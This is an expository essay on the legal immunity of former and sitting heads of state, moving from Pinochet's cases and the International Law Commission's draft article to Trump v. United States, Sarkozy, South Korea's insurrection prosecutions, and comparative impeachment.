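That month Congress voted 111 to 29 to create a status of former president, with immunity from prosecution and an allowance for anyone who gave up a life seat in the Senate. Chilean appeals courts can lift such immunity, case by case, if they find grounds for a prosecution. In May 2000 the Santiago appeals court lifted Pinochet's parliamentary immunity over the "Caravan of Death", a military mission that had toured provincial prisons and killed political detainees in the weeks after the coup. In August the Supreme Court confirmed the decision by 14 votes to 6.

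On 1 December Guzmán indicted Pinochet over 75 victims. Where nobody had found a body, he charged kidnapping instead of murder. A kidnapping continues until the victim is found, alive or dead, so the crime extended beyond the period covered by the 1978 amnesty. The appeals court suspended the indictment within days, and Guzmán issued a new one in January 2001, after doctors had diagnosed only mild dementia. But higher courts halted the case that July because of Pinochet's health, and the Supreme Court ended it a year later. Pinochet then gave up his Senate seat and took the protection that Congress had created for former presidents. Hugo Gutiérrez, a lawyer in the Caravan of Death case, said that Chile had as much justice as its political transition allowed.

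Pinochet reopened the question of whether he could be prosecuted when he gave an interview to a Miami television station. He was lucid enough that in May 2004 the appeals court ruled, by 14 votes to 9, that he could be. The Supreme Court agreed in August by a single vote. In July, a US Senate subcommittee had reported that Riggs Bank in Washington had helped him hide between $4 million and $8 million, and Chilean tax authorities sued him that October. The hidden money hurt him among conservatives who had excused the killings, because they had always described him as an honest soldier.

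In December 2004 Guzmán indicted Pinochet again, over nine disappearances and a murder. Other judges followed with indictments for disappearances in 1974 and for kidnapping and torture at Villa Grimaldi, a secret prison. In March 2005 the Supreme Court upheld his immunity over the 1974 car bombing in Buenos Aires that killed Carlos Prats, his predecessor as army commander. But in September it lifted his immunity over the killing of 119 dissidents. He was under house arrest for the Caravan of Death when he died on 10 December 2006, aged 91. By then he faced some 300 criminal complaints, and no court had convicted him.

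### The limits of the precedent

Before Pinochet's arrest, no foreign country had arrested a former head of state for international crimes, and after 1999 retired dictators had to be more careful about travelling abroad for medical care. The March 1999 ruling was legally narrower than its reputation suggests. It bound only British courts. The majority agreed only that Pinochet had no immunity for torture covered by a treaty that all the states concerned had joined, and the judges who would have gone further were too few to form a majority. None of the judges doubted that he would have been immune if he had still been president.

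The case offers mixed evidence about the role of power. Personal immunity can't explain why Pinochet stayed free from 1990 to 1998, because it had lapsed and had never bound Chilean courts. His command of the army better explains his freedom at home. Police arrested him in London after he left the country where soldiers would protect him, and Chile's full diplomatic support did not free him. But he had already lost his army command by then, and Guzmán had opened his investigation before the arrest, so the London detention can't fully explain what Chilean judges did later. They lifted his immunity only after he returned, but Chile also had a recently reformed Supreme Court and, from March 2000, a socialist president. These causes are difficult to separate with evidence from only one country.

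In the end, illness protected Pinochet more than any legal doctrine did. British and Chilean authorities both stopped cases against him because of his health. Rulers tend to reach court late in life, if at all, so delay and infirmity often go together.

### The Commission's list of crimes

The International Law Commission took up the immunity of officials in 2007 and set out to write a general rule, which the Lords had not needed in Pinochet. Under what is now draft article 6, functional immunity "shall not apply" to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. A court therefore does not have to decide whether a president who orders torture is acting officially.

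If this rule had been in force in 1998, Pinochet could not have used immunity against charges that the killings of the 1970s were crimes against humanity. He would still have escaped extradition for most of them, because extradition separately required that the act was already a crime in Britain.

The last three crimes are recent additions. On first reading, in 2022, the Commission left out aggression, the crime of waging an illegal war, because a national court would first have to find that a foreign state had committed an act of aggression. Eighteen states asked the Commission to include it. Deng, in her Völkerrechtsblog article, objects that neither they nor Claudio Grossman Guiloff, the Chilean member who steered the text as special rapporteur, answered that difficulty. Among governments that sent comments, she found only Sierra Leone asking to add slavery and the slave trade. The worry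 about aggression is fair, since nobody can try a president for starting a war without judging his state, which functional immunity exists to prevent.

The Commission normally works by consensus, but it has had to vote on this article twice. In 2017 the vote was 21 to 8, with one abstention. On 28 April 2026 it was 23 to 4, with three abstentions, according to *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin (2026), who were assisting the Russian member, Evgeny Zagaynov. He had asked for the vote and opposed the article. Only 12 of the 34 members from 2017 were still on the Commission for the second vote. On 15 May the members adopted the whole text without another vote, and in July they approved its commentary, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

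### Whether the practice is too thin

Critics say that the article lacks both the general practice and the belief in a legal duty that custom requires. The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3729th meeting* (2026) contains the arguments five members made for this view the day before the vote.

Bimal Patel of India went through the precedents and found that most had another explanation. After the Second World War, the Allies tried Germans following an unconditional surrender, or under prisoner-of-war conventions that let the captor try them. Other tribunals rested on agreements between states. He also argued that the Commission had ignored decisions not to prosecute. When a prosecutor drops a case because he believes a foreign official is immune, that decision is state practice even though there is no judgment to cite. Patel's example was a French prosecutor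 who declined to pursue Donald Rumsfeld, the former American defense secretary, on the ground that Rumsfeld had acted as part of his job and was therefore immune.

Patel's argument was weaker when he called the International Court of Justice's Habré case the best example of a court upholding functional immunity. The court ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré or extradite him, and Chad had already waived his immunity.

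By Zagaynov's count, 54 delegations commented on the article in the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions. Eight said that it reflected existing custom, 15 said that it did not, and the other 31 took no position on the point. Zagaynov opposed the article, but even a supporter would have to show that a great many of those 31 agreed with it to establish a general consensus.

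Carlos Argüello Gómez of Nicaragua objected that the court decisions behind the article came mostly from Europe and were all against officials of developing countries whose governments had differences with the country holding the trial. Comparing Rumsfeld's case with Pinochet's gives his objection some force, since both men had left office and both faced allegations of torture. But Pinochet's case also shows that an exception to immunity may be good even if prosecutors apply it unequally, and the unequal treatment is an argument for prosecuting Americans as well.

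Two scholars based in Israel raise a more technical objection in a Lieber Institute post, *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026). They draw on Mathias Forteau, a French member of the Commission, who noticed that the special rapporteur had not shown that the defendant's own state had claimed immunity in any of the criminal cases he cited. If no state claimed it, a conviction is poor evidence that the state accepted an exception. They also cite the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2024 upheld French courts' refusal to pursue American officials over the detention of two Frenchmen at Guantánamo.

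Forteau's objection does not apply to Pinochet's case, since Chile expressly claimed immunity and lost. However, the Lords relied on a treaty, so the ruling is good evidence about torture among treaty members but not about, for example, war crimes.

### The reply

Supporters of exceptions to functional immunity answer that state practice has grown. Grossman cited recent court decisions in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina and the United States, and new legislation in Austria and Germany. According to a summary record of the International Law Commission, one member said in 2025 that courts, mostly in Europe, had confirmed the exceptions by convicting foreign officials of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The French Court of Cassation's decision against functional immunity in July 2025 also supports their argument.

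Another reply is to concede the point about custom and say that it does not matter. Mario Oyarzábal of Argentina voted for the article as a desirable development, but in *Explanation of vote by Mario Oyarzábal on Draft Article 7* (2026), which uses the article's old number, he denied that it reflected established law. He was not convinced even of the "discernible trend" the Commission had claimed in 2022. Grossman himself saw merit in not sorting the articles into existing law and new law, because states could decide what they wanted when they negotiated a treaty.

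On the evidence, Oyarzábal has the stronger argument. Eight delegations call the rule law and 15 call it a proposal, so it is not yet a general custom, though it may be a good proposal. If he is right, the article by itself binds no court until there is a treaty, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The governments with the most to fear would presumably stay out. Judges who want to reject a former ruler's immunity could still cite the text, and the Commission's authority may persuade some of them.

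The Commission also attached safeguards, partly to reassure states that feared political prosecutions. Fife (2026) explained in *Statement of the Chairperson of the Drafting Committee* that authorities at an "appropriately high level" have to decide whether one of the listed crimes takes away an official's immunity, and that they need substantial grounds. The country holding the trial can transfer the case to the official's own country. If it does, it suspends its own proceedings and may resume them later. A similar arrangement might have suited both sides in 1999, when Chile insisted that it should deal with Pinochet and Spain had good reason to doubt that it would.

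The duty to notify the official's state also applies before arrest, when a government is about to start criminal proceedings or take coercive measures. This year the drafters added an exception for cases in which a warning would endanger the investigation. The exception is sensible, because a message to Santiago on 15 October 1998 would probably have led Pinochet to fly home. Members also discussed whether a state that claims immunity for its official should accept responsibility for what he did. Such a rule would make governments hesitate to claim immunity for a torturer. The drafters considered the idea too unsettled and left it for the commentary.

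### The reception in the General Assembly

Governments had taken sides before they received the final text. The Lieber Institute post lists Austria, Chile, the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Spain and Ukraine among the states that regard the exceptions as established or emerging custom. It lists Brazil, Israel, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States as disagreeing. Chile has changed its position since 1999, when it claimed immunity for Pinochet.

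Russia restated its opposition when the Sixth Committee took up the Commission's report in autumn 2026. Maxim Musikhin, head of the foreign ministry's legal department, said the articles caused more concern than satisfaction, according to *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. In his view, the court decisions in the commentary were violations of the law by a small group of countries, not evidence of a new rule. He said the text could not serve as the basis for a treaty and proposed that the Assembly give states several years to study it. Russia and China had also just sent the UN a joint declaration that states must always respect immunity and that breaches may justify countermeasures.

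Musikhin also warned that states which insist on exceptions have no right to expect immunity for their own officials. In practice this is a threat of retaliation, and it will matter most to countries whose officials travel within Russia's reach. In a sense, though, supporters of the article should welcome it, because a rule that also exposed their own former ministers would answer Argüello Gómez's complaint.

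Fedorov and his colleagues had expected the Assembly to take note of the articles and leave the question of a treaty for later, as it did in 2001 with the Commission's rules on state responsibility. National judges would then go on deciding questions of immunity for themselves, so a former ruler's immunity would depend, as Pinochet's did, on which country he was visiting.

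## Presidential immunity in a leader's own courts after Trump v. United States

The immunities that Pinochet and Maduro claimed abroad do not protect a president charged in his own country's courts. His protection there depends on his country's constitution and how its judges interpret it. Some countries protect a president only until his term ends, while others also protect him afterwards for what he did as president. Until 2024, American lawyers widely assumed that a former president could face criminal charges like anyone else. On 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court held that a former president usually cannot be prosecuted for his official acts.

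### The older American position

A. Ernest Fitzgerald lost his job in an Air Force reorganization and sued former president Richard Nixon for approving it. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), five of the nine justices held that a former president never has to pay damages for acts within the "outer perimeter" of his official duties. The five justices feared that worry about lawsuits would distract a president, who would be an easy target because his decisions affect so many people. They also wrote that the public has a weaker interest in suits for damages than in criminal prosecutions.

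No court had ruled on criminal charges against a president, so the Justice Department set its own policy. In September 1973, during the Watergate scandal, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that prosecutors could not indict a sitting president, although they could indict a vice president. In 2000 the office reconsidered and reached the same conclusion. Its lawyers reasoned that a president in prison could not do his job, that preparing a defence would take too much of his time, and that even an indictment would weaken his authority. For that last reason they also rejected a compromise in which a grand jury would indict him at once but the trial would wait. They accepted that prosecutors could charge him as soon as he left office.

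The opinions bind federal prosecutors but not courts or state prosecutors, and some lawyers disagreed with them. In a 1998 memorandum for Kenneth Starr, who was investigating Bill Clinton, Ronald Rotunda argued that the framers could have exempted the president from indictment but did not. The policy comes from the Justice Department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss, so it would probably protect him in practice even if its legal reasoning were wrong.

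### The ruling of 2024

In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump, who had left office in January 2021, on four counts, including conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that after losing the 2020 election he spread fraud claims he knew were false, pressed state officials to change the results and organized false slates of electors. They also alleged that he tried to use the Justice Department and the vice president to stay in power, and that he exploited the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024), this was the first prosecution of a former president for what he did in office.

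Trump claimed absolute immunity for every official act and argued that prosecutors could charge a former president only if the Senate had first convicted him in an impeachment trial. The Justice Department replied that former presidents had no immunity from prosecution, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court rejected both the department's position and Trump's impeachment argument by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, which divides a president's conduct into core powers, other official acts and unofficial acts.

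The immunity is absolute for the core powers, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. Roberts's examples include granting pardons, dismissing senior executive branch officials and recognizing foreign governments, the power on which much of Maduro's case depends. He reasoned that Congress cannot limit these powers, including through criminal law, and that courts cannot hold a trial that examines how a president used them.

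For all other official acts, the immunity is at least presumptive. Prosecutors can overcome it only by showing that a trial over the act would pose no threat to the powers or work of the executive branch. Roberts left open whether this immunity should also be absolute. A president has no immunity for unofficial acts. The court had already allowed a civil suit over Clinton's alleged conduct before he took office to proceed while he was president.

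How much this immunity protects a president depends on which acts count as official, and Roberts defined the category broadly. An act is official unless it is plainly beyond the president's authority. Judges may not ask what his motives were, and they may not call an act unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a law that applies to everyone. Both rules come from *Fitzgerald*, where they made sense because almost anyone could sue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that ignoring motive has a very different effect in criminal law, where it leaves a president immune even when he uses his powers for the most corrupt purpose.

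Roberts also limited the evidence a jury may hear. Even when prosecutors charge a former president with a private crime, they may not use testimony or private records from him or his advisers to examine his official acts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the rest of the opinion but not this part, so it had only five votes. She gave the example of a president who takes a bribe for an official act, where jurors need to hear about both the money and the act to make sense of the charge. Roberts answered in a footnote that prosecutors could prove the payment and use the public record to show that the president performed the act. Prosecutors could therefore still bring bribery cases, but without testimony from advisers about why he performed the act.

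A president who loses an argument about immunity may appeal before trial, although most defendants have to wait for a verdict to do so. Trump's appeals took seven months, and his trial, which the judge had scheduled for March 2024, could not begin during that time.

### Two acts put through the test

Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject some states' electoral votes, or return them to the states, when Congress counted the votes on 6 January. Roberts classified these conversations as official because they concerned the vice president's duty to preside over the count. Trump was therefore presumptively immune for them, and the prosecutors had to show that a trial would not intrude on the executive branch.

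Roberts noted that the vice president presides over the electoral count as president of the Senate, which is not an executive role, and that the president has no part in it. A prosecution might therefore not interfere with the executive branch. But Roberts also noted that presidents rely on the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate to pass laws and confirm nominees, and that the threat of prosecution might discourage them from discussing these matters with the vice president. He sent the question back to the trial judge. The argument about tie-breaking votes is weak, since a judge could allow a charge about the electoral count without exposing any conversation about legislation.

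Trump's dealings with the Justice Department, by contrast, needed no further hearing. The indictment alleged that he had asked for sham investigations of election fraud and threatened to replace the acting attorney general, who resisted. Roberts held that Trump was absolutely immune for these discussions because investigating crimes and dismissing senior officials are executive powers. This part of the ruling matters most for holding a ruler to account, because no court can try a president for how he directs prosecutors.

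Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that, under the majority's reasoning, a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6, a commando unit, to assassinate a political rival would be immune from prosecution. Chief Justice Roberts accused the dissenters of fear mongering with extreme hypotheticals but did not explain why her conclusion was wrong.

If a president ordered the military to kill a political rival, immunity would depend on how a judge classified the order. Chief Justice Roberts listed commanding the armed forces among the president's duties but not among his examples of core powers, and Congress has military powers too. If the judge treated the order as an exercise of a core power, the president would be absolutely immune. If the judge treated it as an ordinary official act, prosecutors would have to show that a murder trial posed no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority,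 which would be hard because presidents regularly order lethal raids. Their best argument would be that killing a rival is so far beyond a president's authority that it is unofficial. But the judge could not consider the president's motive, or call the order unofficial just because murder is a crime.

Sotomayor's one-word answer is therefore too confident. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson put it better in a separate dissent, writing that such a president would have "a fair shot" at immunity and that the answer would always be that it depends.

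Barrett's method would make the case much easier. For official acts outside the core powers, she would first ask whether the criminal statute covers the conduct. The federal murder statute covers only unlawful killings, which leaves room for authorized military operations but presumably not for murdering an opponent. She would then ask whether applying the statute would intrude on the executive branch, and it is hard to see how a ban on killing rivals would. Barrett thought the court should have ruled that Congress can sometimes criminalize a president's official acts. She also considered Trump's alleged organizing of electors private conduct and saw no plausible argument for barring its prosecution.

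### The argument over a bold president

Roberts worried that presidents trying to act lawfully might avoid decisions they thought best for the country if they expected criminal charges after leaving office. Prison is a greater deterrent than damages. Federal conspiracy law is broad, and critics accuse virtually every president of failing to enforce some statute, so a prosecutor in a new administration could usually find something to charge. Without immunity, Roberts predicted, the executive branch would become one that "cannibalizes itself", with each president free to prosecute the one before.

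Sotomayor replied that presidents had always lived with the risk of prosecution after leaving office. When Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon in 1974 for any federal crimes he had committed as president, and Nixon accepted, both men assumed that prosecutors could otherwise charge him. At Trump's second impeachment trial, his lawyers told the Senate that a court could try a former president like any other citizen. Sotomayor also argued that grand juries, the burden of proof and appeals protect former presidents from baseless charges.

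Roberts answered that the country's practice proved nothing, since no court had ever had to decide the question. The practice did not settle the law, but it is good evidence of how presidents behave. Presidents who believed that prosecutors might one day charge them still ordered invasions and covert operations. Sotomayor therefore has the stronger argument on whether the threat of prosecution makes presidents timid. The fear of retaliation is harder to dismiss, because once one administration has charged a former president, the next has a precedent and perhaps a motive to do the same.

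*Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), a law review essay, concludes that the Trump opinion "fails badly" on constitutional text, history and the principle of limited power. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for their speeches and debates, but it does not mention immunity for the president. Alexander Hamilton wrote that a president would be liable to prosecution after his removal from office. Youngstown is the 1952 case in which the court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Roberts described the president's core powers as "conclusive and preclusive", a phrase he took from a concurring opinion in that case.

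Defenders of the ruling have a stronger case on the core powers. The Justice Department itself accepted that Congress could not make a pardon or a veto a crime, and Sotomayor conceded that a narrow core immunity had some intuitive appeal. The immunity for other official acts has less support. As the legal site Lawfare explains, Roberts arrived at it by weighing the benefits of bold presidential action against the value of enforcing the criminal law. The text of the Constitution does not set those weights, and the justices who decided *Fitzgerald* gave criminal prosecution more weight than a suit for damages.

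### What became of the cases against Trump

Jack Smith, the special counsel who had brought the election case, responded with a new indictment in August 2024. It kept the four charges but left out Trump's dealings with the Justice Department. After Trump won the presidential election in November, Smith asked Judge Tanya Chutkan to dismiss the case because the department's opinions forbade him to prosecute a sitting president. She did so on 25 November, without having decided which of the remaining acts were official under the Supreme Court's test.

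In theory, prosecutors could charge Trump again after his second term. However, the usual five-year time limit for federal crimes ran out in January 2026, and courts have not decided whether it pauses while a defendant is president. If it does not, the department's policy of delaying prosecution could protect him permanently.

The other federal case concerned classified documents that Trump had kept after leaving office. Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed it in July 2024, ruling that Smith's appointment was unlawful. Justice Clarence Thomas had questioned the appointment two weeks earlier in his concurring opinion in the immunity case. After the election, the Justice Department dropped its appeal against Trump. In Georgia, state prosecutors had charged him with racketeering over the 2020 election. An appeals court disqualified the district attorney, Fani Willis, over her relationship with a prosecutor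 she had hired, and her replacement dropped the case in November 2025. He gave several reasons, including that no one could realistically make a sitting president come to Georgia for trial.

Only the New York case survives. In May 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Trump on 34 counts of falsifying business records to conceal a $130,000 payment to the adult film performer Stormy Daniels before the 2016 election. He denies wrongdoing. In December 2024 the trial judge, Juan Merchan, rejected his claim of immunity. The next month, ten days before the inauguration, Merchan sentenced him to an unconditional discharge, which leaves the conviction standing without a penalty.

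The payment and the false records look private under any version of the test. Trump's better argument is about evidence, because his trial took place before the Supreme Court restricted the use of official acts. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Gets Fresh Chance To Overturn Stormy Daniels Hush Money Conviction* (2026), his lawyers object to testimony about Oval Office conversations and White House operations, and to the use of his social media posts. Prosecutors reply that they tried him for falsifying records, not for talking to his staff or posting online. Law360's *DA Says Trump's NY Hush Money Conviction Must Stand* reports that they told a state appeals court the ruling left the conviction "unaffected".

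Trump has also tried to move the case from state to federal court, where he could argue that immunity cancels the verdict. Alvin Hellerstein, the federal judge who also had Maduro's case until his own death in October, refused three times, the last on 28 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump loses bid to move already-decided criminal hush money case* (2026). Hellerstein wrote that presidential immunity does not extend to hush money or to the cover-up of an embarrassment. On 23 November a federal appeals court reversed him in a two-page order. It found that a defendant can sometimes move a case even after a conviction and that Trump had shown good cause for a second attempt, according to WSB Radio's *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026).

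The appeals judges did not rule on immunity. They told the federal trial court to decide promptly whether to take the case. Their order also halts Trump's ordinary appeal in the state courts, which had heard argument on 5 November. His lawyer had told the appeals judges that without federal intervention he would probably wait years to reach the Supreme Court, according to KSL's *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path*.

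Immunity for official acts did not by itself end any of the four prosecutions. It delayed the federal election case until Trump won back the presidency, and the Justice Department's policy against prosecuting a sitting president then ended it. It is hard to tell how much law and how much power contributed to that outcome, because Trump was about to gain legal protection and control of the federal prosecutors on the same day. He later appointed Todd Blanche, his lead lawyer at the New York trial, as attorney general. The New York prosecutors do not work for the president, and only their case reached a jury verdict before he returned to office.

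### France and the Sarkozy ruling

French law gives a president temporary immunity during his term and permanent immunity for his official acts. Under Article 67 of the constitution, as parliament amended it in 2007, no French court can make a president testify or allow anyone to investigate or prosecute him during his term. Time limits for bringing cases stop running while he is in office, a point American law leaves open, and proceedings can start or resume one month after he leaves. The permanent immunity has exceptions for the International Criminal Court and for removal by parliament.

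Nicolas Sarkozy, president from 2007 to 2012, has tested both rules. Prosecutors allege that in 2005, when he was interior minister and preparing to run for president, his camp sought campaign money from the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. They say it offered favours in return, such as help lifting the arrest warrant for Abdullah al-Senoussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief, whom a French court had sentenced in his absence to life in prison for the 1989 bombing of an airliner that killed 170 people. Sarkozy denies it. In 2025 a Paris court convicted him of criminal conspiracy and sentenced him to five years, although it did not establish that Libyan money had reached his campaign. He spent 20 days in prison before judges released him pending appeal.

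On 30 November 2026 the Paris appeals court upheld Nicolas Sarkozy's conspiracy conviction and five-year sentence. It found evidence of passive corruption, which means accepting a benefit in return for using one's public position, but could not convict him on that charge because he had presidential immunity at the time of the events, according to The Korea Times' *Sarkozy, first ex-head of an EU state ever imprisoned*. His temporary protection had lapsed fourteen years earlier, so only the permanent one could have prevented a conviction. The conspiracy charge survived because the secret talks with Libya began while he was a minister and had no such immunity.

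The presiding judge said the extreme seriousness of the facts required a prison sentence, The Irish Times reports. But the judges did not send Sarkozy, who is 71, back to prison immediately, and he can remain free during a further appeal. The Court of Cassation will review only the law, not the evidence, according to Cyprus Mail. The scope of immunity is a legal question, so the court could consider it if either side raises it.

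According to these reports, the division means that a politician who agrees to a corrupt bargain before an election can go to prison for the agreement but may be immune for acting on it once in power. The American rule is stricter on this point because Roberts's footnote allows prosecutors to charge a former president with taking a bribe for an official act.

France, however, does not treat everything a president does during his term as official. Sarkozy was president when he illegally financed his failed 2012 re-election campaign, but he could still be convicted because he broke the law as a candidate, and that conviction is final. Roberts likewise suggested that a president sometimes speaks as a candidate or party leader. If Chutkan's case had continued, the distinction between official and unofficial acts would probably have decided much of it.

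### South Korea and South Africa

Article 84 of South Korea's constitution bars prosecutors from charging a sitting president with any crime except insurrection or treason. In January 2025 they used this exception to charge Yoon Suk Yeol with insurrection, when parliament had impeached him but he was still in office. The exception matters because a president who tries to keep power for good is most likely to do so through insurrection. American law has no equivalent exception, and under Roberts's test a president who used the army to stay in office could at least argue that his orders were official acts.

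Article 84 of South Korea's constitution refers to charging a president, and it is unclear whether it also stops a trial that began before the president took office. Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025 while he was a defendant in several cases. Within a week, a court in Seoul cited Article 84 and postponed one of them indefinitely. As in Trump's case, winning an election helped the defendant more than any argument about the charges.

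Article 84 of South Korea's constitution gives a president no protection after the term ends, and courts had convicted four former presidents by the time Yoon took office. These convictions are the closest parallel to the cycle of prosecutions that Roberts feared, but they offer little support for his claim that the risk of prosecution makes presidents timid, since Yoon still declared martial law.

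South Africa's 1996 constitution gives the president no immunity from prosecution. In April 2009 prosecutors dropped corruption charges against Jacob Zuma, the leader of the governing party, about two weeks before the election that made him president. They said recorded telephone calls showed political interference in the timing of the charges. Judges later found the decision to drop the charges irrational. Prosecutors reinstated them in March 2018, a month after Zuma's party forced him to resign.

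Zuma had no legal immunity during those nine years. Litigation over the dropped charges accounts for some of the delay, but as president he also appointed the head of the prosecution service. The case suggests that a ruler's hold on power can delay a trial even where the law allows it immediately.

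## Removing or trying a leader who is still in office

Zuma was not tried during his nine years as president, which fits the claim that rulers are held to account only after they lose power. Other cases fit it less well. South Korean investigators arrested Yoon Suk Yeol while he was still president, Benjamin Netanyahu has been Israel's prime minister for most of his corruption trial, and legislatures in Brazil, Paraguay and Peru have ended presidents' terms early. Whether these cases refute the claim depends on how much power each leader still had when the process began.

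### Who accuses and who decides

Impeachment is a form of accountability even though it sends nobody to prison, and most constitutions have one body accuse the leader and another judge the case. In the United States, a simple majority of the House of Representatives can impeach, and the Senate then holds a trial and can convict with two-thirds of the members present. In Brazil, two-thirds of the lower house must back the accusation. The president must then step aside for up to 180 days while the Senate holds the trial, and the Senate also needs a two-thirds vote to remove the president.

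In South Korea, judges decide whether to remove an impeached president. Two-thirds of the National Assembly must vote to impeach, and the president's powers then pass immediately to the prime minister until the Constitutional Court rules. In 2004 the court returned President Roh Moo-hyun to office. It held that a proven violation of the law justifies removal only if the violation is grave and removal is necessary to repair the constitutional order.

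In Paraguay the Senate decides whether to remove an impeached president. In June 2012, a week after 17 people died in a clash over occupied farmland, the lower house impeached President Fernando Lugo by 76 votes to 1. The Senate removed him the next day by 39 to 4, after giving him two hours to present his defence. The charge was poor performance of his duties, a ground for removal under Paraguay's constitution, and nobody accused him of a crime. The Supreme Court declined to intervene.

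South Korea's Constitutional Court could require a grave violation of the law before removing a president, while Paraguay's senators needed only enough votes. But politics can affect judges too. By the time the Korean court ruled on Roh, voters had given his party a majority in parliament.

In 2017, 149 constitutions provided for removing a head of state. Of these, 59% listed crimes as a ground and 46% listed violations of the constitution, but only 13% allowed removal for general dissatisfaction. In 61 countries, a court or constitutional council had to approve the removal. *Impeachment in Comparative Perspective* (2024) points out that constitutions almost always set these procedures rather than leaving them to ordinary statutes. A president with a friendly majority therefore cannot easily rewrite them.

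### How often it succeeds

Legislators threaten impeachment far more often than they carry it out. Between 1990 and 2018 they made at least 210 proposals to remove 128 heads of state in 61 countries. These ranged from a call by a few deputies to a vote of the whole chamber. Parliaments passed an impeachment vote 22 times. Ten presidents lost office in proceedings that involved impeachment, about one in thirteen of those targeted, and nine others left before the process was complete. When removal succeeded, the opposition usually controlled the legislature and had also won over some members of the president's own party.

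The differences between countries have more to do with leaders' power than with their conduct. Ukrainian legislators made 25 proposals in those years. Russian legislators made 13 in the 1990s and none between Vladimir Putin's rise to power and 2018, and better conduct by Putin is unlikely to explain the drop.

In new presidential democracies between 1974 and 2003, nearly a quarter of presidents faced an attempt to remove them. Presidents were more likely to face one if they had strong legal powers or if there was scandal or street protest. They were better at fending off attempts if their party held more seats in the legislature.

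These figures can't show which rules work best. The legal scholars Ginsburg, Huq and Landau, quoted in International IDEA's *Removal of Presidents*, warn that rules on removal influence both how presidents behave and how readily legislatures act. If a president behaves well because he is easy to remove, the rule has worked, but no impeachment will appear in the data. The figures are more useful for testing the common objection that removing a president mid-term damages democracy. All nine countries where the ten removals took place still counted as full democracies on a standard index two years later, though ten cases cannot prove much.

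### South Korea

In 2016 South Koreans learned that President Park Geun-hye had been taking instructions from a friend, Choi Soon-sil, who held no office and had extorted money from large companies. Hundreds of thousands of people protested in Seoul, and Park's approval rating fell to 4%. That December dozens of legislators from her own party joined the opposition in impeaching her. On 10 March 2017 the Constitutional Court upheld three of the seven charges and removed her. Prosecutors had to wait until her removal ended her constitutional immunity. They arrested her later that month, and a criminal court sent her to prison.

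Yoon's case moved faster because insurrection is an exception to that immunity. Late on 3 December 2024, frustrated by an opposition that controlled the legislature, he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators pushed past armed soldiers and police and voted the decree down, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it about six hours after he announced it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber but that he did not obey. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

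The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party walked out, leaving the Assembly without a quorum. A week later, 204 of the 300 members voted for impeachment. The opposition bloc held only 192 seats, so at least 12 members of Yoon's party must have voted for it too. The vote suspended his powers.

Yoon was still president in name when investigators tried to arrest him on 3 January 2025, but his security service turned them away. They returned on 15 January with thousands of police, and most of the guards stood aside. Prosecutors charged him with insurrection that month. In March a court released him over a dispute about how long he could lawfully be held. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April, and in July a special counsel investigating the martial law declaration had him arrested again.

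He has since faced several trials. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (News, *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, the first of his convictions to become final. The offences included bypassing cabinet members before he declared martial law, falsifying and destroying the proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In November an appeals court upheld an 18-month suspended sentence for lying during his 2022 campaign. If that verdict stands, his former party must repay 39.7 billion won in campaign funding, about a third of its assets (CNA, *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election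 conviction*). Yoon denies wrongdoing and says he was using his powers as president.

On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned part of the conviction of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, but confirmed that the martial law decree was unconstitutional and illegal. Prosecutors had treated Han's call for a cabinet meeting as an attempt to make the decree look legitimate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports the majority's reasoning that a meeting could not have constrained Yoon, who went on television as soon as he had a quorum. Yoon's ministers therefore did not check him that night, and he was stopped instead by legislators he did not control and soldiers who did not fully obey.

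The ruling Democratic Party called the Han decision a "judicial insurrection", and some of its leaders threatened to impeach the chief justice, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. A legislature can use impeachment to remove a president who abuses his power, but it can also use it against judges whose rulings it dislikes.

### Brazil and Paraguay

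The charge against Dilma Rousseff of Brazil was much less serious. Her government had used an accounting manoeuvre to spend money that Congress had not authorized, as earlier governments had done. But she had won re-election only narrowly in 2014, the economy was stagnating, and investigators were uncovering vast corruption at the state oil company. The second-largest party in the lower house turned against her during the impeachment. On 31 August 2016 the Senate removed her by 61 votes to 20. Her vice president, Michel Temer, whom investigators had implicated in corruption more directly than they had Rousseff, served out the term.

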